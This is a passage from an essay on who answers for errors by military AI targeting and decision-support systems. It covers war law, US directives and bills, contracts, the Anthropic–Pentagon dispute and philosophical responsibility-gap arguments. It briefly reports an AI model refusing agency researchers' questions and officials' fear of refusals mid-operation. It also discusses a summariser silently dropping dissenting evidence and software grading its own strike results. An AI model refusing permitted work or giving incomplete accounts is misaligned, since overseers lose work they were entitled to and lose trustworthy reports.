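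Recklessness lies in between. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute generally requires more. If tests had shown the general that the detector was wrong half the time over farmland, striking on an unchecked alert might be a war crime by the tribunal's standard but not under the Rome Statute. The UN mission's finding on Minab relies on recklessness, so it would be hard to turn into a conviction at the International Criminal Court, even if the United States were a member.

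Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or should have known of crimes by their subordinates and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and detection software cannot commit one. The words "should have known" seem to fit a commander who ignored warnings about bad software, but that commander is not liable under this doctrine if the analysts and officers below all made honest mistakes.

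International criminal law therefore leaves most carelessness to each country's own military discipline. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to cover this gap. Under them, a state would pay for serious violations even if no one proved criminal intent. Her proposal concerns autonomous weapons, but it would work at least as well for decision support, since it does not depend on who or what made the mistake.

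Victims would still need somewhere to bring a claim. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people, relatives sued the United States and several companies involved in building the system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law exempts wartime combat from such claims, and it extended this protection to the companies. Iran also sued at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996, with $61.8 million for the families and no admission of legal liability. A relative whose government had not taken up the case would have received nothing from either court.

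Some national courts are less reluctant to judge military decisions. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled Afghan compound in 2007, because the government had not adequately shown what information had made the compound a military target. A government that faces such a court has a strong reason to keep records of the information behind a machine's recommendation.

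### The Red Cross and the military lawyers

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision-support systems can help forces comply with the law, for instance by revealing civilians whom staff had overlooked. But it insists that these systems support human judgement, not replace it. Users should be able to understand a system's limits, compare its output with other sources, and slow the pace when they need more time. For the river strike, the committee would ask whether anyone had checked the tractors using a source other than the detector.

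Military lawyers generally reply that the law requires care but doesn't prescribe a particular way of taking it. Commanders have always acted on reports from people they never met and could not question, and a detector with a known record may deserve more trust than an exhausted observer. A commander who left a useful system switched off might even breach the duty of precaution. People can also die because of delay if the brigade crosses while the staff are checking. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* adds that legal obligations fall on people rather than weapons, and that commanders must decide in good faith on the information available to them.

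Both positions leave the decision with a person and allow that person to rely on a machine that is reliable enough. They differ on how much an individual commander must do to find out whether it is. The lawyers' comparison with a human observer is fair only if someone has tested the detector in similar terrain and weather and told the commander the results. Few commanders are likely to have received such results.

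### American orders

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which once switched on can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this refers to broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive does not require a human to approve each shot.

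The river detector does not attack anything, so the directive would cover it only as part of a weapon system. On its own, it comes under a national security memorandum that President Biden issued in 2024, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law institute. The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems and assess their risks. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements when they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and can renew the waiver every year without limit. The memorandum offers no remedy to people harmed by a system. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to revise it.

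Neither document determines who answers for a mistake. Toh and Ayoub found no guidance in the directive on how to divide responsibility between operators, commanders and companies when a weapon causes unlawful harm. The Pentagon's procedure for investigating civilian harm also does not cover AI's part in a decision. An investigator could therefore follow it after the river strike without asking how often the detector mistook tractors for tanks.

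The directive also requires senior leaders to review a weapon before its development and again before its use, but this requirement applies only to autonomous weapons and has exceptions. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through this review. In 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and contracts that permit "any lawful use". Hegseth wrote that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what their makers intend. Because he put his name to this judgement, Congress can ask him to defend it if a rushed system later causes a disaster, without first finding out which officer did what.

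### The defence bill

Congress may soon write some of these rules into law through its annual defence bill. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would require systems to allow commanders and operators "to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but AI could still help choose a nuclear target.

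The records and near-miss reports would do more for accountability than the phrase about ultimate responsibility. If an analyst notices in time that a "tank" is a tractor, no inquiry follows and the lesson is easily lost. A central collection would show whether the same detector had made the same mistake elsewhere, and if it had, an officer could no longer claim that nobody had known. *AI on the Frontline* (2025), by the Cornell political scientist Kreps, proposes attaching a standard record to every AI-assisted recommendation, with the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence. The bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

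The House passed its own version in July. It would set up a programme to report, track and fix AI failures across the Pentagon, including in software unrelated to weapons, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would cover the river detector, but an outdated database entry that the software displayed correctly might not count as an AI failure.

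Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced a separate bill that goes further in specifying who is accountable. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Pentagon to identify a "designated commander" as legally accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. The commander would be the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon system. The bill applies to weapons whose AI recommends targets as well as to those that fire by themselves.

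The bill would settle whose decision it was, but the highest-ranking officer may be the least able to know that the supposed tanks were tractors. A senior commander responsible for thousands of strikes could become a nominal approver or a scapegoat. A less conspicuous clause might help more by requiring systems to show operators, in near real time, how good and how sufficient the underlying data are. If "image last checked in 2013" had appeared beside the Minab coordinates, the approving officer would have had something specific to explain. But the clause might not apply to a platform that only analyses intelligence, because lawyers could argue that it is not part of a weapon system.

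None of these provisions is law yet, and the two chambers could drop any of them. The Senate failed to open debate on its bill in July, and negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

A British Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, JSP 936, requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. That officer could be questioned about testing and training even if they had no part in the river strike. But the directive is an internal order and gives the families no right to bring a claim.

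In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for using AI, one of which calls for "clear human responsibility" to ensure accountability. The principles leave each member to decide who is responsible and to impose any penalty. Another principle calls for AI applications to be traceable, which would matter a great deal if three countries had contributed to one strike.

The European Union's AI Act is much more detailed, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires high-risk civilian systems to be overseen by people who are aware of automation bias. A border police force could therefore face stricter legal duties than an army using nearly the same detector. The Act still covers a general-purpose language model that a company sells to both civilians and an army, but the army's use of it is exempt.

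The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the ground that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. International law binds the army but contains no equivalent of the Act's technical requirements, so European governments that want such rules for their forces must write their own.

### Who owns an error under a contract

Under the standard American government contract for commercial products, the seller is not liable for consequential damages, meaning losses that result from a defect in something the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has bought licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System as a commercial product. The parties may have agreed on different terms, but under the standard ones the Pentagon might get its software repaired and still bear the cost of a wrong strike.

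Under the same standard contract, the seller promises that the product is fit for the purpose the contract describes, so whether an error counts as a defect depends on that description. Software that correctly displays a bad record meets a contract for displaying intelligence, but the same result is a defect if the contract requires the software to flag contradictory intelligence. It therefore matters what Maven's contracts required at the time of the Minab strike.

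A more basic weakness, according to Toh and Ayoub, is that the buyer may be unable to tell whether there was a defect. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, reviewed how suppliers had followed its guidelines for responsible AI. Contractors had often left out sensitive information and even basic facts about how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check for itself and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

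Flexible contracts known as "other transactions" have also grown, from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. They let the Pentagon buy prototypes quickly, but contractors can keep more of the intellectual property, including in technology that the government paid them to develop. An army can therefore use a model without having the right to inspect it. After the river strike, investigators might need the company's permission to examine the training data, unless the contract already gave them access.

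The victims are in a weaker position than the Pentagon. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, American courts have generally protected military contractors whose products followed reasonably precise specifications approved by the government, provided the contractors warned the government of dangers known to them but not to it. This condition gives companies some reason to put known weaknesses in writing. Relatives of people killed in combat would also have to overcome the exemption that defeated the Vincennes families' claims.

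### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest public dispute over military AI contracts is about who may limit how a model is used. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its model Claude became one of the few that American forces could use on classified systems. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

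Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. The Brennan Center explains that the company was also worried about surveillance using bulk data that the government can buy, such as location and financial records. Analysing such data may be lawful only because the law is older than the tools, in which case an "all lawful purposes" clause would provide no protection against it.

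The Pentagon mainly argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces do. Officials also feared that Claude might get people killed by refusing a task in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news article. Those limits are much broader than the two that Anthropic says it wanted. The company's general terms of use may have been more restrictive than the terms it was willing to sign with the Pentagon.

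In February 2026 Anthropic rejected Hegseth's demand to remove the limits. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He relied on two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. American forces kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

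Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one was unlawful and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. She permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing it.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the Department of War's supply chain under a law called FASCSA. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority therefore did not need to find bad intent on Anthropic's part. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's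 objection that a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA, too, requires malicious intent.

Some of the evidence for a risk was thin. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after installing it, and the company had resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also found that the company was designated because it had refused a contract term, not because of its public statements, although Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from essentially the same record.

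On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, and it estimates its own losses in the billions of dollars. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation stands for now, and Michael said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities".

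The Pentagon's argument about democratic control is reasonable, since voters can remove a president but not a software company's directors. Anthropic's argument about reliability is also reasonable, because a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails. Neither argument requires treating the company as a saboteur. The Pentagon could have refused Anthropic's terms and bought another model.

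Whoever wins, the outcome will have little effect on an ordinary error in decision support. If Claude had summarised the reports about the river but left out the one that mentioned tractors, and the general had approved the strike, the weapon would not have been fully autonomous and no American would have been under surveillance, so both of Anthropic's limits would have allowed this use. The Pentagon's clause would have allowed it too. The dispute is about who decides what the model may do, and a settlement on either side's terms could still leave open who answers for a bad summary.

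### A black box inside a black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes national security agencies as a black box because they work in secret. When they adopt AI systems whose reasoning is hard to follow, they put a second black box inside the first. The public cannot see what an agency does with such a system, and the agency's own operators, lawyers and commanders may not understand why it produced a particular result. Outsiders who normally check on the agency face both obstacles.

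Her argument leaves room for some oversight. The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified files, interview staff and criticise a programme publicly. In 2022 the office found that the Army had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept a headset on which it planned to spend up to $22 billion. An inspector could check whether such measures exist for the river detector without understanding how it works. However, the defence secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry that would require access to operational plans or sensitive intelligence, and must tell Congress when this happens.

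Courts see much less. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear a case brought by relatives of two Yemenis killed by an American drone, because it held that judges should not second-guess a decision to attack. When judges do take a case, they tend to defer to the government. In the Anthropic ruling, the majority resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Even so, the litigation revealed a refusal by Claude, inside a government agency, that might otherwise have stayed secret.

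Legislators can hold closed hearings, demand documents and withhold money. But under the 2024 memorandum, agencies do not have to give Congress their lists of high-impact AI systems, so a committee may not know which system to ask about. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to report waivers of its weapons directive to the defence committees, but this requirement does not cover software outside the directive. Trump has also ordered federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information from them and to work with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. This could slow an inquiry that went to Palantir to bypass the Pentagon.

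Political conditions for oversight may soon improve. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and have promised "intense oversight" of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Legislators also need technical staff, because a committee will learn little from a log of model outputs if nobody there can interpret it.

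Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law for high-risk national security AI, partly modelled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve operations and inform the intelligence committees. The law would ensure that a senior official signs off on a system before its use and that some legislators know it exists. She also looks to less traditional checks, such as allies and technology companies. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company that tries to act as a check can lose its government customer, though allies who share intelligence may have more leverage.

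The second black box is also easier to open than the first in some respects. A committee can ask how often a detector labels a tractor as a tank, who knew, and who decided that the rate was acceptable, without needing to know why the detector makes the error. These questions are about test records and people, and they go unanswered mainly because of secrecy.

### What states have agreed

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. It affirmed that international law applies to such systems throughout their life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views. The resolution is not binding. It confirms that a state cannot escape the duty of precaution by blaming its software, but it adds no new duty and does not specify who must answer for errors.

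A 2023 American-led declaration deals with decision support more directly. The more than 50 states that endorsed it agreed to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, to make their methods auditable, and to train users to resist automation bias. These commitments would help an inquiry into the river strike, but they are voluntary, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed them. International support has also become less certain. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on military AI, and the United States and China were not among them.

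Governments have moved further on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, with two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Even a strong treaty on weapons that fire by themselves might not cover a system that only recommends targets to a commander.

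The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and does not mention the armed forces.

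A public promise by two rivals has some value, because either can cite it when the other appears to break it. But neither government has explained what a human must do to count as involved. In Minab, people reviewed the building several times over the years, and a senior officer approved the strike.

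## Philosophical arguments about whether there is a gap

A court can order a state to pay for a wrong strike without finding that anyone deserves blame. Whether anyone does is a moral question, and since 2004 philosophers have argued over whether learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Most of them were thinking of machines that act on their own. When software labels tanks or summarises reports, a person still takes the action, so some of their arguments apply only in part.

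### Machines that nobody can predict

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias, who then worked at a German university's computing centre, argues in four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. Somebody controls an ordinary machine. The manual tells users what it will do, so they answer for normal operation and the manufacturer answers for defects.
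3. Neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what a learning machine will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with an office lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. He thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so society has to deal with the responsibility gap.

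The third step combines two claims. The first is that the machine keeps learning while in use, so mistakes are part of how it works. This doesn't apply to the image detectors described earlier, which stay the same until engineers retrain them. The second is that neural networks store what they have learned as numbers nobody can interpret directly, so engineers can discover a network's behaviour only by testing it. This is true of detectors and language models, but test results give users some control. Matthias disagrees, because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. However, we blame drunk drivers for taking a risk even though nobody could have predicted which pedestrian they would hit. Similarly, a general who knows that a detector often mistakes tractors for tanks can't predict today's mistake, but can decide not to strike until the target has been checked again.

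Matthias considers having an expert check every output and take responsibility for it, but calls this a "trivial solution". Using the example of a cancer-detection program for rural areas without a pathologist, he writes that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That is wrong for much intelligence work, as the earlier launcher example shows. The detector saved most of the searching time even though an analyst checked every alert.

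His point is stronger when the machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast for the supervisor to follow, as when software discards most of 5,000 messages before an analyst sees any.

Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This suggests he now attributes the gap at least partly to a lack of political will, which is easier to remedy than unpredictability.

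### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous drone that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The drone has not malfunctioned; it understands the situation and acts for its own reasons, perhaps that prisoners would be a burden to guard. Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Respect for enemies requires this, and relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers three candidates for this responsibility and rejects each.

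The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But if they warned buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. A machine that really makes its own choices will also make some that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

When an artillery shell lands off target, the commander is responsible because they accepted that risk by ordering the shot. But if a weapon selects its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander.

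The machine cannot bear the blame either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be fully responsible. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

This argument mostly does not apply to decision support. The river detector makes errors but does not choose to attack, so it resembles the artillery, for which Sparrow accepts that the commander is responsible. He also writes that human approval of each attack would avoid the dilemma for a time, although he expects faster combat and jammed radio links to remove people from the decision.

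Sparrow then raises a harder case, in which a fighter pilot relies on a computer that turns sensor data into icons marked as friend or foe. He leaves open whether the pilot can still be held responsible if an icon is wrong, but the answer seems to depend on what the pilot could have known. A pilot with two seconds to decide and no other source of information is not to blame, and would be equally blameless if a human radar operator had misread the screen. An inquiry could question the operator, but with a computer it has to question the people who tested the system and approved its use.

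Those people may have done careful work, in which case nobody is to blame. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in war. He objects to ways of fighting that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. We would have to look at many cases to find out whether decision support typically does this. Minab does not look like an example, since commanders reportedly knew their information was old.

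### Too many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, trace the problem of many hands to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and later by Bovens. Even when investigators know who did what, each person's contribution may be small or seem reasonable given what the others were supposed to do. If blame should match a person's own fault, nobody deserves much of it, however terrible the outcome. This argument applies fully to software that only provides information, because it does not depend on machines acting alone.

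Suppose four reviewers check a target file independently, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that a barracks has become a school. All four will miss the change 24% of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). A reviewer who misses it has done no worse than most would. But a manager who knows these figures can calculate that risk and must decide whether to accept it. The person who designs a process can therefore deserve more blame than anyone who works in it.

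This reply is weaker when nobody designed the whole process, for example because one agency's database, another's software and a third's staffing developed separately over decades. The best person to question may then be an official who knew about the weakness in the process and had the power to fix it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes the problem worse because data pass through more organisations, and a person harmed by a wrong entry may not know whom to ask. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues the opposite, on the grounds that human judgement in war has always been opaque, shaped by fear, memory and time pressure, whereas AI systems can record the information considered and the options rejected. Such a record could help investigators work out what each person contributed, but if several people were each slightly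 at fault, it would not make any one of them seriously at fault.

### The risk a commander controls

Other philosophers think Sparrow was too quick to rule out holding the commander responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) examines what it means for a commander to have control.

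Himmelreich first defines a responsibility gap more precisely than earlier writers. It exists when something that can make decisions but cannot be morally responsible does *x*, nobody is responsible for *x*, and a human who had done *x* would have been. He then says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order for which both of these are true:

- If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
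- If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who sends out an autonomous drone may not control whether it bombs a particular group of surrendering soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have spared them. But the commander controls whether there is a risk of such a bombing, because sending out the drone creates that risk. Himmelreich argues that this control partly grounds the commander's responsibility, provided the commander had a real choice about using the drone.

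A defender of Sparrow could reply that this makes the commander responsible for risking lives, but not for these deaths. If 100 commanders take the same risk and only one of their drones kills prisoners, all 100 made the same choice. This is a real puzzle about blame, but it also arises with drunk driving, so it is not specific to machines.

Himmelreich's conclusion is easier to reach when a person makes the final decision. The general's order determines whether missiles hit the tractors, so the general controls the particular outcome as well as the risk. The strike also does not meet the first part of Himmelreich's definition, because a human ordered it.

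But his argument also helps less here, because he deliberately sets aside what the commander knew. The general by the river had complete control over the strike but a false belief about what it would hit. There might still be a responsibility gap for the false label itself, because the detector labelled the tractors as tanks, and a human analyst who carelessly did the same would deserve blame. Even then, somebody selected the detector and set its threshold, and that person might be responsible for the error.

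### Whether missing blame matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap. He disagrees both with pessimists, who want to restrict or ban such systems, and with optimists, who accept that there is a gap and try to bridge it. In his view, moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. One objection is that institutions can abuse this flexibility. A defence ministry can always find an officer to blame, but Matthias was asking whether blaming that officer would be fair.

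According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but thinks these need not be a problem. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This argument is mainly about words. It may show that Königs needs another name for harm that no one is to blame for, but it does not show that such harm is worse than other harm.

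Whether missing blame matters depends on what blame achieves. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, blame discourages carelessness, reinforces shared norms, gives victims some compensation and directs their anger at a legitimate target. Some of this can be done without blame, since a state can compensate families without proving fault and inspectors can discourage carelessness before anyone is hurt. Condemning a wrongdoer is harder to replace, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that people who want someone to condemn may settle for a scapegoat.

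Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. We accept that a bridge may collapse with nobody to blame, as long as its builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if it reduced the overall risk, minimised the risk to each person, and failed as rarely as technology allowed.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it is still unclear what reasonable care means for AI. Engineers who set the limit themselves may honestly conclude that they did everything possible, while an informed outsider would have expected more. The objection is especially strong for military systems with unpublished error rates. Developers cannot excuse an error as part of an acceptable failure rate if nobody has measured that rate. Also, unlike people who benefit from a bridge they cross, families beside a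 river gain nothing from the detector that endangers them.

Danaher goes further than Königs. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, because some choices are tragic and a machine can relieve people of part of the burden. That may be humane when someone must choose among terrible options, but feeling the burden of a strike also gives an officer a reason to check the target again.

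### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think much of this debate goes wrong by treating responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four kinds, each of which can fail separately:

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | How it might fail in the river strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong one intended, foresaw or could control | Everyone had a good excuse for believing the label |
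| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | The general can say only that the screen showed tanks |
| Public accountability | Explaining official conduct to a public forum | The supplier keeps the test results from parliament |
| Active responsibility | Taking care in advance to prevent harm | The supplier and the army each assume the other has tested the detector over farmland |

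Matthias and Sparrow were writing mainly about culpability, and a gap there does not imply one in public accountability, or the reverse.

Active responsibility can fail because people do not realise they have a duty, or because they know it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully but break the law because of poor training or pressure from superiors. The Minab staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may be a similar case.

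Making algorithms explainable would not close all four gaps. An expert may explain an error months later, but that does not help the officer who had to act on the output. Explainability is also not always necessary for blame, since a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system can be culpable because it is unpredictable. New liability rules have limits because a rich company may pay and continue as before.

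Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined in 2018 by two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the people and machines, taken together, to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the presence of civilians. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use to understand its abilities and limits, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

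The tracing condition is hard to meet because engineers often have the technical knowledge while officers expect to answer for the result. An army could meet it by giving a particular officer the test results and enough training to understand them. Before using the system, it could ask each unit to name that officer. If a unit can't, there is probably a gap in responsibility.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

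Institutions can also blame someone too much. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person closest to the machine takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, which protects the rest of the system. The public may see this as accountability because a named person is punished.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that people who answer for an organisation's decisions need both a reason to fear punishment and enough discretion to act differently. People in a moral crumple zone fear punishment but lack that discretion. An officer who must approve a recommendation every 72 seconds, and whose superiors complain about every refusal, is probably in one. An analyst with an hour to spare and a clear photograph of a plough is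 not, and should not be able to use the concept as an excuse.

Rules that require a human to approve every strike can appear to close the responsibility gap while creating a "moral crumple zone", in which the approving officer takes the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. Whether this happens depends on working conditions, so investigators would need to know how many recommendations the officer handled that day and what had happened to colleagues who rejected some.

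### Delegation to something that cannot be punished

Martin defines intelligence as a form of delegation, so if relying on someone else's report were enough to create a responsibility gap, every intelligence service would have had one from the start. But delegating to software differs from delegating to a person, because software cannot be accountable for the task it takes on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines intelligent delegation as handing over authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), accountability steadies people's behaviour before anything goes wrong, because they know that their conduct now can affect their future. This effect is lost with an AI system. When the system fails, the people around it have to respond and deal with the consequences.

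Developers can train a system to be more cautious, but they decide what it should be cautious about. A human analyst who ignores a colleague's objection may worry about looking foolish later. If an AI summariser has no similar worry, someone with influence over its design or use needs to worry instead.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes how delegation can also weaken a commander's understanding of the facts. AI systems rank and filter information before people see it, so part of the decision is made before a person considers it. After an operation, commanders may judge the results using data from the same systems that informed their decision, and can then mistake consistency in the data for accuracy.

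Suppose the detector is wrong about half the time over farmland. If an army strikes 100 of the "tanks" the detector finds there, about 50 will be tractors. If the same software then counts the wrecks, it may classify many of the tractors as destroyed tanks, and the army could believe that almost every strike succeeded. If engineers use those images for training, the next version will learn the same mistake.

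The essay offers no cases or measurements showing how often this happens. It also overstates existing safeguards by claiming that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in all operational use of AI-based systems. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it appears to support Matthias, since everyone inside the loop may sincerely believe that the detector works. But their ignorance is avoidable, because someone let the software assess its own results when a few independent photographs could have exposed the problem. Annett and Giordano acknowledge that continuous checking takes some of the time the tool saves, so commanders are tempted to skip it. A commander who skips it has a poor excuse for not knowing about the problem.

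### An analyst signs an incomplete summary

In the earlier news-monitoring example, 30 reports described an imminent crossing and one local journalist wrote that the bridging equipment was for flood repairs. Suppose the journalist is right, and civilian engineers are using the equipment to replace a bridge. An analyst asks the software whether the brigade is preparing to cross, and the software passes the five passages closest to the question to a language model.

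If the software had chosen five reports at random, the journalist's report would have had a 16% chance of inclusion (5 ÷ 31). Its actual chance is probably lower, because a report about flood repairs is a poor match for the question. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) lists rapid filtering of large datasets among the tasks suited to AI. Such filtering saves a great deal of time, but here it removes the only dissenting report.

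According to the summary, a crossing is likely. The analyst opens all five citations, finds no errors and signs. The general bombs the equipment and kills nine engineers.

Matthias's argument is weak here. The software's makers could not have foreseen this particular report, but anyone who knows about the five-passage limit can predict that minority views will sometimes be left out. Sparrow's main argument does not apply, because a person chose to attack. But the general is in much the same position as Sparrow's pilot, with a clear paragraph and no sign of what is missing from it. By Himmelreich's test, the general controlled the strike, while the analyst controlled a risk, because a second search for other explanations would probably have found the journalist's report.

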